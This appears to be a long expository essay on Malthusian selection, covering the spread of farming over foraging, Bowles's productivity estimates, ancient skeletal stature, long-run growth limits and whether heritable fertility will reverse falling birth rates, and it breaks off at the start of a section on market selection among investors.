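In its modern form the argument has two assumptions. The first is that output per head falls as population grows, because each person has less land to work with. The second is that population grows when income per head is above a fixed level and shrinks when it is below. At that level births balance deaths, so the level depends on disease and on how early people marry as well as on food. Economists often call it subsistence, but it doesn't necessarily mean hunger.

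A simple version makes output per head equal to technology times the square root of land per person:

$$y = A\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}}$$

Here $y$ is income per head, $L$ is the amount of land, $N$ is the number of people, and $A$ is technology, meaning how much people can get out of given land and labour. If $y^*$ is the fixed level, population stops growing at

$$N = L\left(\frac{A}{y^*}\right)^2$$

Doubling $A$ therefore ends with four times as many people, each with the same income as before. How long that takes depends on how strongly births and deaths respond to income. The table starts with 100 people on 100 units of land, at the fixed income of 1. Technology then doubles, and in each generation the population is multiplied by the square root of income.

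| Generations after the doubling | People | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 141 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 183 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 258 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 348 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 394 | 1.01 |

With generations of 25 years, three quarters of the gain in income per head is gone within a century, and almost none is left after 400 years. By then the population is four times as large, and incomes no longer show that people were once richer.

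Continual progress changes this only if it is fast. Technology that improves by 0.05% a year supports population growth of 0.1% a year, and under the table's rule the population grows that fast when income is only 5% above the fixed level. If technology improved by 1% a year, income would have to be about 2.7 times the fixed level before population growth could keep up.

Selection enters the model once people differ in the income at which their numbers stop growing. Suppose two communities compete for the same land. One marries late, so its population holds steady at an income of 1.5, while the other marries early and holds steady at 1. At any income in between, the early marriers grow in number and the late marriers decline. Crowding eventually pushes everyone's income down to 1, at which the late marriers shrink by 18% each generation. Late marriage therefore disappears, even though it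 kept incomes high while everybody practised it, provided that children follow their parents' custom and the late marriers can't keep the others off their land.

### How farmers displaced foragers

Assadi uses the rise of farming as his historical example of competition leading people to an outcome they would not have chosen. Farming produced more food per unit of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people. When growing populations brought farmers and foragers into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

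On this account, farming could spread even if farmers were no healthier or happier than foragers. If a valley can feed either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers can be shorter, sicker and more tired and still take it over. Selection could favor farming because children of farmers learned to farm, farming communities grew faster, and the advantage lasted for millennia.

The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that a mistake needs somebody to make it. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, so nobody could choose between a world of farmers and a world of foragers. He thinks most people would probably have kept foraging if they could have chosen, because early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease.

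Ancient DNA supports the part of this account about population numbers, at least in Europe. The first farmers in most European regions descended largely from people who had come from Anatolia, so farming spread across Europe mainly because farmers themselves spread. Whether the farmers were worse off is harder to establish.

### Calories for an hour's work

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested the rival explanation that farming was simply an easier way to get food. He estimated the calories produced per hour of work, using archaeological evidence and records of recent foragers and of farmers who worked with hand tools where land was fairly plentiful. His estimates for farming counted the time spent husking and grinding grain, which sometimes took half or more of farmers' working hours, and allowed for seed and for storage losses of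 about 10%. Cereal farming returned 1,041 kilocalories per hour, 63% of the 1,662 returned by wild foods.

Farming also carries more risk. Foragers who have a bad week can get food from luckier neighbours, but a drought ruins a whole village's harvest at once. Bowles roughly estimated the effect of this risk by combining seven centuries of estimated maize yields from Colorado with data on how many young children survived among Kenyan women with different amounts of land. The risk was equivalent to losing 8% of average output for a farmer with two crops, and 2% for a forager who lived off nine species. After adjusting for this risk and making a small adjustment for the delay between planting and eating, farmers' returns were 58% of foragers'.

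These averages cover very few foraging societies, whose returns vary widely. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 0.5% on one statistical test, but nearly 8% on another, which compares the means directly. But the biases in the data mostly favour farming. Modern crops yield far more than the first ones did. The harvest from a given amount of seed has at least quadrupled in the last seven centuries. Recent foragers live on poor land because farmers took the good land long ago.

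One bias works in the opposite direction, because the first farmers may have had more land each than recent ones. Using data from 19 farming families in the Gambia in 1949, Bowles estimated that doubling their land would raise output per hour by less than 8%, and he increased all the farming figures accordingly. The same data show how much the Malthusian example depends on its assumption that output rises with the square root of labour. In the Gambia, output rose with the 0.8th power of labour, so doubling the workers on the same land would cut output per worker by 13%, compared with 29% in the example. If that held everywhere, population would have to grow 32-fold, rather than fourfold, to absorb a doubling of technology. An estimate from 19 families is very rough, and crowding probably reduces output per worker more where land is scarce, but the fourfold figure is clearly only an illustration.

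Brian Fagan, an archaeologist not involved in the research, said in the Associated Press article *Why the switch from foraging to farming?* (2011) that specialists had already suspected early farming was not necessarily more productive than foraging. He thought Bowles's contribution was to draw attention to the social and demographic reasons farming spread.

### Why anyone started

Bowles suggests that people took up farming, despite its low yield per hour of work, because the first to farm a little probably did gain. A family's best foraging might yield 2,500 kilocalories an hour, its worst 800, and a small garden 1,000. Replacing the worst hours of foraging with gardening would make the family better off, even though gardening yields much less than its average hour of foraging. This fits the evidence that many peoples grew a few crops for a very long time without depending on them, and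 that domesticating rice in China may have taken as long as 5,000 years.

The same reasoning makes full-time farming harder to explain. A family that already farms most of the time does only its most productive foraging, so farming more would mean replacing foraging that yields 2,500 kilocalories an hour with farming that yields 1,000 or less. Bowles suggests that a few groups nevertheless found it worthwhile to farm full-time, because of local weather, good soil or a shortage of game, and that farming then spread from them. Settled parents could raise children more easily than parents who were always on the move, which in Malthusian terms lowered the income at which population stopped growing. Stored grain and livestock were worth stealing, so farmers also had reason to acquire weapons, and they had enough people to use them against their neighbours.

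A mathematical model described in The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* implies that farming could emerge even if it were no more productive than foraging.

If Bowles is right, many early farmers made sensible choices, and their descendants still ended up working harder for their food. This qualifies Assadi's claim that nobody chose farming. People may well have chosen to plant a garden, and some foragers may have joined farming villages willingly, but no one chose a world in which most people could no longer forage.

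### Shorter skeletons

Early farmers' health and their returns per hour of work can't be inferred from each other. As Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011), the first farmers in many regions were smaller and sicker than foragers, but living close to one another and to animals could explain that without any shortcoming in the farming technology.

Archaeologists judge childhood health partly from adult height. Several earlier studies found that the first farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them. But height also depends heavily on genes, and European populations changed as migrants arrived. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, therefore compared the height of each skeleton with a polygenic score for height from the same person's DNA. Their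 sample was 167 adults who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago: 23 before farming, 46 in the Neolithic (the first farming period) and 98 later.

Neolithic people were about 4 cm shorter than earlier foragers. The table shows how much shorter they were than expected from their genes, relative to people of other periods. $P$ is the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if there were no real difference.

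| Neolithic people compared with | Shortfall, using the height score | Shortfall, also correcting for ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier foragers | 3.82 cm ($P$ = 0.040) | 2.82 cm ($P$ = 0.12) |
| People of later periods | 2.21 cm ($P$ = 0.068) | 0.38 cm ($P$ = 0.74) |

The height score alone probably corrects too little, because it accounts for only 8% of the variation in height among these skeletons and so misses many genetic differences between populations. Adding ancestry probably corrects too much, as Marciniak and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts some of the same genetic effects twice. The real shortfall may well lie between the two figures, and the sample is too small to rule out one close to zero.

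Other evidence is just as uneven. An earlier study by Cox and colleagues, using more than 1,000 skeletons and more than 1,000 genomes (mostly from different people), found similar heights just before and just after farming reached Europe. Marciniak and colleagues also looked for porous patches in the skull and eye sockets and for bands of thin tooth enamel, all of which can result from illness or hunger in childhood. At least one of these marks appeared in 14 of 18 complete Neolithic skulls, 10 of 18 from the Copper Age and 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age. Only five complete skulls were older than farming, too few for a comparison. The marks were common in Bronze Age people even though they were taller than Neolithic people.

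Early European farmers probably grew up somewhat less healthy than foragers, but the evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as Diamond's. Assadi's broader point requires only that farming could spread without making people better off, and Bowles's figures, though rough, give fairly good reason to believe that.

### Why income outran population after 1800

The Maddison Project, an effort by economic historians to estimate past national incomes, puts world output per head at about \$1,100 in 1820 and \$15,000 in 2018, in 2011 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Income per head rose about fourteenfold while world population grew from about 1 billion to 7.6 billion, so total output grew roughly a hundredfold. The gains reached some countries much later than others. The early figures are rough, but no plausible correction would remove the rise.

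Population grew faster than ever before in response to higher output, but technology improved faster still. From 1820 to 2018, income per head grew by about 1.3% a year and population by 1.0%, which in the square-root model implies that technology improved by about 1.8% a year. Population would have had to grow by 3.7% a year for those two centuries to cancel the effect on income per head. Only a few small religious groups have grown at close to that rate for long. With the technology of 2018, it would take about 1.4 trillion people, 190 times the actual population, to bring incomes back to their 1820 level in the model.

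The true number would be higher, because doubling the population lowers income per head much less in an industrial country than it did in a farming one. Factories and offices need little land, and coal and oil supplied energy that people previously had to get from fields and forests.

Birth rates also fell as countries grew richer, which contradicts the model's assumption that higher income brings faster population growth. Economists still argue about the causes, which include fewer deaths in childhood, the cost of education and better contraception. The fall matters most for the long run, because if population had merely grown too slowly to keep up with technology, it would catch up once technology slowed down, but with low birth rates it might not.

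### The dream time

The economist Robin Hanson, in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), argues that today's prosperity is a brief exception. He expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence in many separate societies, with slow growth and few new discoveries, and in these respects to resemble ancient foragers more than people today. The title refers to the founding age in Aboriginal Australian belief, which sets the values and laws of later society. Hanson thinks our descendants will tell legends about the present in much the same way.

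The case for a return to subsistence is that income per head can't keep growing forever, while some groups will keep multiplying. Hanson notes that richer nations have had fewer children, but points to the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as groups that were growing much faster than the people around them. He argues that unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy and bring income per head back down. He still expects the people in this world to be basically happy.

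Assadi draws on Hanson's argument and adds that people struggling to survive would have less surplus to spend on whatever they value. Rich people can live long and comfortably while acting on beliefs and values that don't help them survive or have more descendants. Hanson calls all of these "delusions", but the word covers both mistakes and informed choices, and selection may work against either. Someone who pays for a useless medical treatment has made a mistake, but someone who decides to have two children and plenty of free time may understand the consequences.

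Hanson thinks the choices of this period could have lasting effects even if incomes return to subsistence level. People in this unusually connected and fast-changing world might do something wonderful or horrible, for instance with nuclear weapons, that permanently changes their descendants' options.

### How long growth can last

The argument that growth must end is mostly arithmetic. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), takes an economy that grows by 2% a year and continues it for 8,200 years:

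$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

The galaxy probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without greatly exceeding the speed of light. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Hanson's own calculation uses slower growth over a longer period. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{3000}$ in a million years.

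The limit on energy use is much closer. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, and the sun gives off about $4 \times 10^{26}$. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would equal the sun's whole output in about 1,550 years.

However, economic value is not the same as energy or atoms. Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, describes some readers' objection that people could keep making life better through creativity, for example by writing better novels, without using more material. Physics alone can't rule this out, but the numbers make it hard to believe. In an economy $3 \times 10^{70}$ times as large as today's, someone who owned one part in $10^{60}$ would have the equivalent of 30 billion present-day world economies. Better novels would have to be worth that much to somebody. Karnofsky allows that some technology might support such an economy, but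 wouldn't bet on it.

Other readers accepted the arithmetic but wondered why anyone should care about a limit thousands of years away. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, replies that such periods are short compared with the millions of years that, on his count, humans have existed, or the billions that human civilisation might still have. People have farmed for more than 8,200 years. The limit is irrelevant to forecasts of the next few decades, but it shows that growth like that of the past two centuries can't be normal over a very long future. The arithmetic doesn't establish when growth will end, and it gives no reason to expect incomes to fall when it does.

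### Was the world before 1800 Malthusian?

Calling the present an exception assumes that the Malthusian model describes the rest of history, which is disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark argues that it does, and that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person in the Stone Age. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues reconstructed English national income from 1270 onwards and found that income per head had roughly doubled by 1700, when population was only a little above its medieval peak. In a strictly Malthusian economy, better technology should have produced more people rather than higher income per head.

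The Black Death provides evidence for both sides. It killed about 40% of the English after 1348, and the survivors became richer, as the model predicts. When the population recovered in the sixteenth century, builders' wages fell steeply, which also fits. Yet by Broadberry's estimates, income per head did not fall back to its old level. This may be partly because people worked more days each year.

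The economist Lemin Wu has raised a more basic objection. Grain helps people raise more children, but music and fine cloth mostly don't. Improvements in making cloth could therefore raise living standards indefinitely, even if population growth cancelled out every improvement in growing grain. If living standards stagnated for thousands of years, Malthus's mechanism can't be the whole reason. Wu suggests that selection between groups held them down, because groups that concentrated on grain grew faster and sent out more migrants, who spread their way of life at the expense of groups with a taste for cloth.

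If Broadberry is right, income per head in England rose by about 0.16% a year for four centuries, so the pull towards a fixed level of income was weak. A weak pull may still return incomes to subsistence over thousands of years once technology stops improving, but this is less certain than the simple model suggests. Wu's objection focuses on competition between groups rather than on land. Such competition could operate even in a rich economy if the groups that consumed least for pleasure grew fastest.

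### Staying rich without growth

In the square-root model, income per head would stay constant if technology stopped improving and population stopped growing. It would return to subsistence only if population kept rising after technology stopped improving.

If technology never improved beyond today's level, even slow population growth would eventually erase the fourteenfold gain in income per head since 1820. This would take about 530 years if the population grew by 1% a year, and about 5,250 years at 0.1%. The gain would be permanent only if the population as a whole, including any groups that go on having large families, did not grow. Whether births will stay that low depends on how faithfully such groups pass on their customs.

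The other possibility is deliberate limits on births, which Hanson allows for when he mentions strong central controls. A reader commenting on his essay thought such limits more likely than he did, arguing that whoever is in charge will tend to restrict reproduction where it causes problems, so some parts of the universe may be crowded and poor while others stay thinly populated and rich. But a community that limits its numbers can keep its high income only as long as it can stop faster-growing neighbours from taking its land, and most foragers were unable to stop farmers from taking theirs.

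## Falling birth rates and the groups that keep having children

In the mid-1970s women worldwide had about four children on average. Today they have about 2.2, and if the decline continues, world population will peak this century and then shrink. An argument from biology leads to the opposite forecast. Some people have large families even where contraception is cheap and small families are normal. If their children tend to do the same, people like them will make up a growing share of each generation, until the population grows again. The two forecasts differ in how closely they assume children follow their parents in family size, and in how far ahead they extend.

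### Two early predictions

Ronald Fisher looked for inherited differences in family size in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2019) gives his figures. A woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had. A daughter gets half her genes from her mother and about a quarter from each grandmother, so doubling the first figure and quadrupling the second gives two estimates of heritability, 0.42 and 0.44. Fisher put it at about 0.4. If daughters had only imitated their mothers, the grandmother's effect should have been nearer 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04.

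Early evidence on whether women tend to have as many children as their mothers did was inconsistent. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a study from the 1890s of upper-class British families. Among 1,000 mother–daughter pairs from titled families, in which both marriages had lasted at least 15 years, the correlation in number of children was 0.21. Among 4,418 pairs from a broader mix of upper-class families, in which only the daughter's marriage had to have lasted that long, it was 0.04.

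In *The Next Million Years* (1952), the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, made a similar argument to Bostrom's half a century earlier. He thought contraception had cut the link between wanting sex and having children, so people who want children for their own sake will leave more descendants than people who merely want sex. He called the first group *Homo progenitivus* and the second *Homo contracipiens*, and expected the first to replace the second. He allowed that this might take hundreds of generations, or many thousands of years, whereas Collins and Page expect to see the effect by 2100.

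### Why a heritability of 0.3 adds 0.3 children

The average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 5 children, an average of 2. Five of the eight children come from the family with five children, two come from the family with two, and one is an only child, so the average child comes from a family with 30/8, or 3.75, children. If family size is at all heritable, this difference pushes up the next generation's average.

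To calculate by how much, Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when events happen independently at a constant average rate. If women average $f$ children, the share who have exactly $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{f^i e^{-f}}{i!}$$

A family of $i$ contributes $i$ children, so the share of children who grow up in such families is $i\phi_i/f$. The average child's family size, $\theta$, is therefore

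$$\theta = \sum_i i \cdot \frac{i\phi_i}{f} = \frac{\mathrm{E}(i^2)}{f}$$

If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so $\mathrm{E}(i^2) = f + f^2$ and $\theta = f+1$. The average child then comes from a family exactly one child larger than the average woman's, whether women average six children or one.

The rest of the calculation uses the breeder's equation, $R = Sh^2$, with $S = 1$. Collins and Page set heritability at 0.3, the middle of the usual range of estimates, so each generation has 0.3 more children per woman than the one before. They divide a generation into six five-year steps, so the rise is 0.05 per step. A country at 1.3 births per woman would take 2.7 generations, or 80 years, to return to 2.1, roughly the replacement level for a population with low mortality.

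The one-child gap depends on the Poisson assumption. In general the gap is the variance of family size divided by its mean, which can be far from 1. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) lists some small Polish samples from the 1970s. Among 31 primary-school teachers in one town, the average was 2.65 children and the variance 0.72, so the gap was only 0.27 and a heritability of 0.3 would add 0.08 children. In one rural sample of 28 women the gap was 1.9. If almost everyone has two children, selection has little effect, however heritable the remaining differences are.

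There is decent evidence that the differences are partly genetic. Researchers estimate the genetic contribution by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half as much of their variable DNA. Collins and Page cite a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. This is what we would expect if selection had already removed most of the genetic variation that mattered under the old conditions, and contraception and new careers then made other genes matter. In later Danish and American studies, heritability was mostly between a quarter and a third, but a change in conditions could lower it as easily as raise it.

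The United Nations' forecasting method assumes that once a country's birth rate has finished declining, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with their equation. The table gives their median results.

| | Births per woman, 2095–2100: UN method | With heritability | Population in 2100: UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
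| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 | 660 million | 800 million |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 | 500 million | 650 million |

Africa's figures barely change, because most African countries were still in the middle of their fertility decline. In the heritability version, there is less than a 5% chance that world population stabilises this century.

### What has happened since

Forecasts have since fallen. The UN now expects a population of about 10.2 billion in 2100, more than a billion below the UN-method figure in the table. It expects the population to rise from 8.3 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, a report for World Population Day. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (July 2026) gives the same peak. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and territories, including China, Japan and Russia.

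Even this may be too high. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* describes a study by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that world fertility is probably below replacement in 2026 for the first time. They found a falling trend in 219 of 236 countries and no sign of levelling off in any of them. If the trend continues, population will peak at about 9 billion by 2056. Their estimate of current fertility is close to the UN's. Replacement for the whole world is slightly above 2.1 children per woman, because more girls die young in poor countries, so an average of 2.2 is already close to it. The 30-year gap between the two projected peaks comes largely from different assumptions about future fertility.

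Rich countries offer a more direct test of the heritability model, which predicts that their birth rates should rise by 0.05 children per woman every five years, or about 0.07 between 2016 and 2023. Over that period, birth rates fell from 1.57 to 1.38 births per woman in the European Union and from 1.82 to 1.62 in the United States. Selection may have kept them from falling further, but the declines show that other influences were several times as strong.

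Collins and Page had warned that this could happen. They assumed in their simulations that no new shocks or lifestyles would reduce births, but they listed several that might, including robotics, medical technology and virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. They also argued that a new influence would have to be different in kind from the old ones, because people in rich countries already had nearly complete control over births, very low child mortality and high female employment. Birth rates fell anyway, so either such an influence appeared or the old ones were still lowering births.

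### Retention times fertility

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) reply most directly to the heritability model in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They accept that people from large families tend to have large families themselves, and that some groups have more than enough children to replace themselves. Population can still shrink forever, because some children from those groups will choose to have small families.

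Their model counts only women and divides them into two types. High-fertility women have $F_H$ daughters each, which is more than 1, and low-fertility women have $F_L$, which is less than 1. A daughter of a high-fertility mother keeps her mother's type with probability $p_H$, and a daughter of a low-fertility mother keeps hers with probability $p_L$. If $H$ and $L$ are the numbers of each type, the next generation is

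$$\begin{pmatrix} H' \\ L' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} p_H F_H & (1-p_L)F_L \\ (1-p_H)F_H & p_L F_L \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} H \\ L \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row counts high-fertility women by adding the daughters who stayed in their mothers' high-fertility group to those who switched from the low-fertility group. The bottom row does the same for low-fertility women.

In the simplest case no daughter of a low-fertility mother switches, so $p_L = 1$. The high-fertility type then multiplies by $p_H F_H$ each generation, and it dies out if

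$$p_H F_H < 1$$

A high-fertility group whose women average 1.5 daughters, or about three children, disappears if fewer than two thirds of the daughters follow their mothers in having large families. The rest of the population then dies out too, because its women have too few children to replace themselves.

Arenberg and colleagues also work through a case with switching in both directions. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, low-fertility women have 0.33, and the two types keep 80% and 75% of their daughters. The matrix is then

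$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.0825 \\ 0.24 & 0.2475 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's larger eigenvalue is 0.987, so the population eventually shrinks by 1.3% per generation and halves in about 52 generations. It declines even though selection favors high-fertility women, as supporters of the selection argument expect, and they end up as three quarters of the population. A survey would also find that women from larger families had more children.

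It takes very little to reverse the result. A low-fertility woman eventually contributes about 0.11 high-fertility women through descendants who switch back, since $0.0825/(1-0.2475) = 0.11$. The number of high-fertility women therefore holds steady when

$$1.2\,p_H + 1.2\,(1-p_H) \times 0.11 = 1$$

which gives $p_H = 0.813$. Raising retention from 80% to 81.3% stops the decline, and at 85% the population grows by almost 4% per generation. The example proves that inherited fertility does not guarantee growth, but it says nothing about which side of the line real groups are on.

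Assuming fixed retention also leaves out one way selection can act. If some groups keep 70% of their children and others 90%, the groups that keep 90% will become more common, and average retention will rise even if no group gets better at keeping its children. Arenberg and colleagues allow retention to change over time, and their conclusion holds as long as the product of fertility and retention stays below the line. But in the long run, the group with the highest product matters more than the average group.

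### Do high-fertility groups stay high?

Arenberg and colleagues give reasons to think $F_H$ itself is falling. They compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had had by age 30, using surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries with nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. The number fell in all but two countries. In India, it fell in all 16 groups they formed by region, religion, schooling and whether women lived in a town or the countryside. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

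This is strong evidence against an automatic rise in birth rates, but weaker evidence against a small minority eventually becoming the majority, because the groups are so broad. Rural Muslim women without schooling in north India, for example, number in the millions. A sect that made up one in a thousand of them could double every generation without noticeably changing the group's average birth rate.

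Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured how much the over-representation of large families has raised birth rates. Using surveys from 40 developing countries, he compared average fertility with what it would have been if all the women's mothers had had the same number of children. In countries with fewer than three births per woman, the effect was about 4% on average, and 6% to 10% in the most pronounced cases. The increase of 0.3 children per generation in Collins and Page's heritability model would be 12% of an average of 2.5. If Vogl's 4% recurred every generation and nothing else changed, a country at 1.5 births per woman would need almost nine generations to get back to 2.1, compared with two in the heritability model.

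Vogl also found that the link between a mother's family size and her daughter's can disappear or reverse when birth rates start to fall. Better-off parents used to have more children. Those children got more schooling, which led them to have small families, so women from large families had fewer children than other women. A generation later, educated parents had few children, who were also educated and had few themselves, and the link became positive. In Bolivia, the composition of the population lowered the fertility of women born in 1945–54 by 2% to 3%, though that estimate is statistically weak, and raised it by 6% to 9% among women born in 1975–83. Family size passed from mother to daughter partly through schooling, which doesn't depend on any gene or custom concerned with children, so the link can change as soon as schools or the job market change.

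Other studies agree that the link between parents' and children's family sizes is usually positive, but disagree about how it is changing. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* found that it was small in most places, and stronger among women without schooling and in rural areas. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social background, the link halved between the generation of the late 1920s and that of the 1960s. Most studies of other rich countries found that it held steady or grew.

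Henneberg and Rühli make a more radical claim, that weaker selection is now reducing the human capacity to have children. They argue that birth control has cut the heritability of fertility to near zero, so selection no longer removes mutations that damage fertility, while medical help lets carriers pass them on. By their calculation, genetic causes could make 35% of couples childless in the next century and all of them by about 2300. The twin studies contradict the claim about heritability, which rose as birth control spread. The calculation also assumes that selection against infertility keeps weakening, but it would be extremely strong if infertility left most couples childless, unless medicine gave them children, in which case they wouldn't be childless. Dependence on fertility treatment may grow, but there is very little evidence that everyone will need it.

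### New ways of having few children

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models how fertility can stay low even if every generation inherits a preference for large families from those who had them. In the model, people inherit preferences from their parents but pick up lifestyles from anyone they observe. A population may have many children only because its members have not yet seen another way to live. Once a new lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among people already inclined towards it, who are assumed to be 80% of the population, and birth rates fall much faster than selection could raise them.

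The outcome depends on whether more lifestyles that reduce fertility appear. If there is only one, the people who resist it have more children, pass on their resistance and eventually restore high fertility. If new ones keep appearing, resistance to one gives little protection against the next. For example, a family may pass on its indifference to careers for several generations and then find that its children prefer living alone with good entertainment. Colleran (2016) points out in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that this version of the model also lets people have several preferences and inherit them less exactly, which further slows the return to large families.

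In the model, the dispute depends on whether people invent new lifestyles that lower birth rates faster than selection spreads resistance to them. Invention has easily outpaced selection for more than a century, as contraception, schooling and paid work for women spread across the world. This is harder to sustain over thousands of years, because each new lifestyle must appeal to the descendants of people who rejected the earlier ones. Selection might also favour a general wariness of outside lifestyles, which would protect against many of them at once, and some religious communities already teach something like this.

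### Hutterites, Amish and Haredim

Three groups are the standard examples of continued high fertility. The Hutterites are Anabaptist farmers in North America who hold property in common. The Amish are also Anabaptists, and limit their use of cars, electricity and schooling. The Haredim are strictly observant Jews, most of whom live in Israel and New York. Colleran attributes the persistently high fertility of closed Anabaptist communities to the consistent information their members receive. A girl hears much the same about marriage and children from her mother, her friends and her teachers. Models she reviews suggest that small families can spread despite strong selection against them when people learn a lot from their peers, and that fertility may not decline at all when they can't.

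The table compares rough recent estimates of each group's fertility with the retention that group needs, assuming that 49% of births are girls and that nearly all survive.

| Group | Births per woman | Retention needed to avoid decline | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutterites | About 5 (late 20th century) | 41% | High, but uncertain |
| Amish | About 6 | 34% | 85% or more |
| Haredim in Israel | About 6.4 | 32% | Roughly 85–90% |

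All three pass Arenberg and colleagues' test by a wide margin. An Amish woman with six children has about 2.5 daughters who remain Amish, which is consistent with the Amish population doubling roughly every 20 years. There were about 400,000 Amish in 2024. The Haredim are about 14% of Israel's population, and official projections put them near a third by 2065. There are also signs of selection on retention, since stricter Amish churches have generally kept more of their children than more relaxed ones.

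Extending these trends is risky because a group can keep its members, language and religion while its fertility falls. Henneberg and Rühli put Hutterite fertility in the nineteenth century at about 10 births per woman, and it was still close to that in 1950, when there were about 8,500 Hutterites. Their population had grown by roughly 4% a year for 70 years. At that rate there would now be around 170,000, but there are about 50,000, because they started marrying later and many began to use birth control while remaining Hutterites. Haredi fertility has also fallen, from about 7.5 births per woman in the early 2000s.

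Growth may change the conditions that allow it. The Amish would outnumber today's world population in less than 300 years if they kept doubling every 20 years, but they already can't find enough farmland, and many now work in factories and building trades. Many Haredi men in Israel study religious texts instead of taking jobs, with help from public funds. Other taxpayers can support that more easily when the Haredim are a seventh of the population than if they were half of it. Governments can also intervene, for example by requiring more secular schooling, which might lower birth rates and lead more children to leave these groups. The groups grow quickly inside rich, peaceful societies that mostly leave them alone, and nobody knows how they would fare if they had to run those societies.

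### What would decide the matter

Both forecasts could come true, one after the other. Suppose 10 billion people average 0.71 daughters per woman, or about 1.5 births. Another two million live in closed groups whose women average 1.76 daughters, or 3.6 births, which is far fewer than the Amish have now, and 85% of those daughters stay. If these rates never change, world population falls for about 11 generations, to roughly 480 million, and is back at 10 billion after 20. With 25-year generations, the decline lasts about 275 years and the recovery about 225 more. During the first century, someone looking only at the total would have little reason to doubt that the decline would continue.

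The demographers' trend is the better guide for the rest of this century because selection has only three or four generations to act, the effect Vogl measured is small, and birth rates have recently moved in the opposite direction. The heritability model would gain support if births per woman rose by about 0.3 per generation in countries where they have long been low, especially if the rise came from people who grew up in large families and happened without new subsidies. If births per woman in those countries are still flat or falling in 2060, the model's prediction of such a fast rise will be very hard to defend.

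Over many centuries, the burden of proof shifts to those who expect the decline to continue. A closed group that retains 85% of its children needs only about 2.4 births per woman to maintain its size. For humanity to die out through low birth rates, every group, however small or isolated, would have to fall below its own replacement level and stay there, and no new group could rise above its own. The Hutterite case shows that very high fertility can halve within a couple of generations, but not that it keeps falling past 2.4.

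To settle this, researchers would need to follow the children of closed communities through life, including those who leave, and record how many children they have, because national averages are not enough. Groups whose fertility has already fallen a long way would be the most informative, since the important question is where the decline stops. Researchers would also need to learn whether children who resist one new lifestyle are any better at resisting the next. If they are, the effects of selection can accumulate, and Darwin's *Homo progenitivus* becomes a reasonable long-range forecast. If each new lifestyle instead attracts a fresh cross-section of every group, low fertility could last as long as people keep inventing new ways to live.

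## Investors: does wealth flow to the patient and the well informed?

Wealth can undergo selection even if nobody has children. If one investor's wealth keeps growing faster than another's, the faster-growing investor comes to own a larger share of total wealth and has more influence on prices. The *market selection hypothesis* is the claim that competition moves wealth towards people who decide rationally and forecast accurately. Economists have made this theory more precise than any other account of selection outside biology. Under certain assumptions, they can use a short formula to work out who will eventually own everything, and patience counts in it as well as accuracy. The formula leaves out death, heirs and confiscation, which have greatly affected real fortunes.

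### Firms that survive without maximising profit

Textbooks assume that firms maximise profit, although managers rarely have the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could do without the assumption, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, some of the stranded travellers set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

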